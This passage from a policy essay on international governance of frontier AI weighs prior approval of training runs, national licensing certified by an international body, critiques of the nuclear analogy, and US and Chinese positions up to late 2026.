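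*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would reserve board seats for states both with and without frontier companies. It would also help poorer states monitor companies, and it or another body would share safe AI technology. These measures would give poorer states a real benefit from joining, but would not make the states equal, because the proposal also suggests giving countries with the most advanced AI industries a greater say. The objection therefore keeps much of its force unless the leading states submit their own next models to the same review.

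### Decisions by officials nobody elected

A reviewer who refuses a training run is deciding how much risk people should accept and which benefits they should give up, yet voters can't remove that reviewer. An inspector who reports that a data centre contains 10,000 undeclared chips, by contrast, is stating a fact that others can check.

National regulators, like international ones, are rarely elected, but an elected parliament can change the law they apply. An international body is accountable less directly, through the governments on its board, some of which do not hold free elections. A treaty can strengthen this accountability by requiring the body to publish its reasons and by letting a meeting of governments overrule it. The World Health Assembly did something similar in 2005 when it declined to endorse smallpox experiments that its expert committee had supported.

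Without an international body, company managers make most decisions about AI risk under the laws of a few countries. Trager and colleagues point out that everyone has a stake in AI governance but not everyone has a meaningful voice in it. People in a country with no frontier company have no say in the risks a foreign developer takes. An international body would be only weakly accountable to them, but more so than the developer is now.

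### Limits on the power to refuse

Negotiators could write several limits into an approval rule to answer these objections.

- **Narrow grounds.** By 1965 the IAEA reviewed designs only to check that it could apply safeguards effectively. An AI body could likewise consider only whether a developer had secured its model against theft and restricted its access to outside systems. Rivals would have fewer excuses to refuse, but reviewers could not stop a well-protected run that was likely to produce a dangerous model.
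- **Deadlines with consent by default.** If reviewers do not answer in time, the run may start. This protects developers from endless delay, but if 14 applications arrive and the staff can review only 10 before the deadline, four go ahead unexamined. Default consent suits small runs. For the largest, the body could require explicit consent but send the case to an independent panel if reviewers miss the deadline.
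- **Confidential review.** Reviewers can examine code on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusion. This protects secrets, but the public then cannot judge whether a refusal was honest. The body could publish the legal ground for each refusal without the technical evidence.
- **Reciprocity.** If the United States and China reviewed each other's runs, each would expect retaliation for an unfair refusal. The same fear might lead them to approve each other's dangerous projects. Reciprocity also gives little protection to a state whose reviewer has no projects of its own that could be refused.
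- **Appeal.** A panel outside the dispute could overturn a refusal that lacked good reasons. The right to appeal is most useful if the panel decides within days, because a developer may lose its advantage while its chips stand idle.

Some of these limits conflict. Short deadlines leave less time for careful review, and confidentiality makes an appeal harder for outsiders to follow. The limits also help honest states more than distrustful ones, since the right to appeal will not reassure a government that expects its rival to infiltrate the oversight body.

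### National licences that an international body certifies

Trager and colleagues avoid several of these problems by leaving approval to national governments. Each state would license its own developers, and the International AI Organization would certify the state's regulatory system, not individual companies or projects.

In one version, companies would need a licence for any model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to their national regulator before creating the model. Large AI companies and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company or project. The scheme combines national approval in advance with international checks on how well national regulators do their job.

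Other states would enforce certification through trade. They could ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export advanced chips to them. The Organization might also require states to impose these bans in order to be certified themselves. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, but this rule would make punishment the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

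Aviation is one proposed model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states' safety oversight and helps them correct problems. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The American aviation regulator also assesses other countries itself, and leading AI states might want to do the same.

This design answers the first objection well, because a state's own regulator grants or refuses each licence. It also prevents a rival from blocking a particular run. The national regulator acts as a "firewall" for secrets, since the international staff do not normally inspect leading companies. Setting the standards could still reveal some secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for example, the Organization needs to know how efficient current training methods are. A state could recommend a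 threshold without explaining it, but others might then suspect its motives.

The firewall also hides evidence that rivals would want to see. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who compared IAEA inspections to those of a lift company and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not have "the same credibility". Under the Trager proposal, the United States and China would each inspect their own developers. Neither could easily confirm that the other's regulator had refused a dangerous run, particularly if the developer was important to the government. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into a military programme.

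Certification could become political as well. A rival that could not stop one of a country's training runs might try to withhold certification from the whole country, which would shut its AI industry out of foreign markets. This would be harder to hide than delaying a single application, but much more damaging.

National rules also differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of them regulate the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a verbal description or the type of output, while the European Union and Korea use a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. A certifier would therefore have to judge results rather than simply compare laws. The Financial Action Task Force already judges countries' controls on money laundering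 this way, against 11 outcomes.

Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Nobody has created the organisation it describes, so there is no record of how certification would work for AI.

### Critics who reject the nuclear comparison

Some specialists think the comparison with nuclear oversight is mistaken. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is largely software with countless ordinary uses. They consider AI difficult, if not impossible, to contain, and wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that it posed a catastrophic risk. The attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 caused harm, but they don't settle whether a catastrophe is likely.

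The AI Frontiers article adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China and other countries may learn to make them. The article also argues that even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. A single threshold therefore suits the bomb better than AI.

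Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept more of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They note that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced AI. But companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, so an agreement would have to cover far more organisations than nuclear treaties did. They prefer rules on behaviour to controls on the technology.

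Enrichment plants can serve both peaceful and military purposes, so Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast with AI when they say that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two. Their point about AI is stronger, because the same finished model can help a chemist develop a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A wrongful refusal therefore does more harm when a model has many uses.

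These critics reject the nuclear model more clearly than they reject approval in advance. Afina and Lewis recommend a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the AI Frontiers article lists the FDA among its preferred models. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, though approving a product before release is different from approving its development. The article also recommends the aviation organisation on which Trager and colleagues base much of their plan. The critics' arguments are stronger against trying to stop AI from spreading once it exists than against reviewing a few very large training runs.

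### What governments say they would accept

The American government rejects international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". "SI", short for superintelligence, is his term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had bad elements that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

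Two months earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had also ruled out sharing the technology with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." These remarks reflect a fear of losing both secrets and a lead.

The United States cooperates with countries it trusts. On 15 November it joined nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Such cooperation can help these countries control who obtains advanced technology, but it does not require them to submit their own training runs for anyone's review.

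China has taken the opposite public position. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in November 2025 President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which he said could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". In the reported remarks he did not offer to let such a body inspect Chinese companies or reject their projects. With AI, the leader refuses and its main rival proposes an international body, the reverse of 1946, when the leading nuclear power proposed international control and its rival refused. Both countries' positions on AI fit their interests, so China's support for an organisation is weak evidence that it would accept foreign reviewers.

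In UN talks on AI, developing countries have mainly asked for access to the technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had introduced with more than 140 co-sponsors, most of them developing countries. It calls for help with skills, infrastructure and technology, but does not set up a system for approving or inspecting AI projects. Governments with these priorities might accept oversight that came with technical help, but would have reason to oppose a threshold that applied to them just as they began to catch up.

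American policy may change. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries, some of which then choose light monitoring, while others that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

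For now, the United States and China have agreed on much less. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, which the American government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed, when they met in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement.

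The two governments have not announced any agreement to limit training, admit inspectors or seek each other's approval. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

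Such a channel would carry news only after something had gone wrong. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China also tell each other when they begin large training runs, which would be a form of prior notification. They base this on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies that requires each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres.
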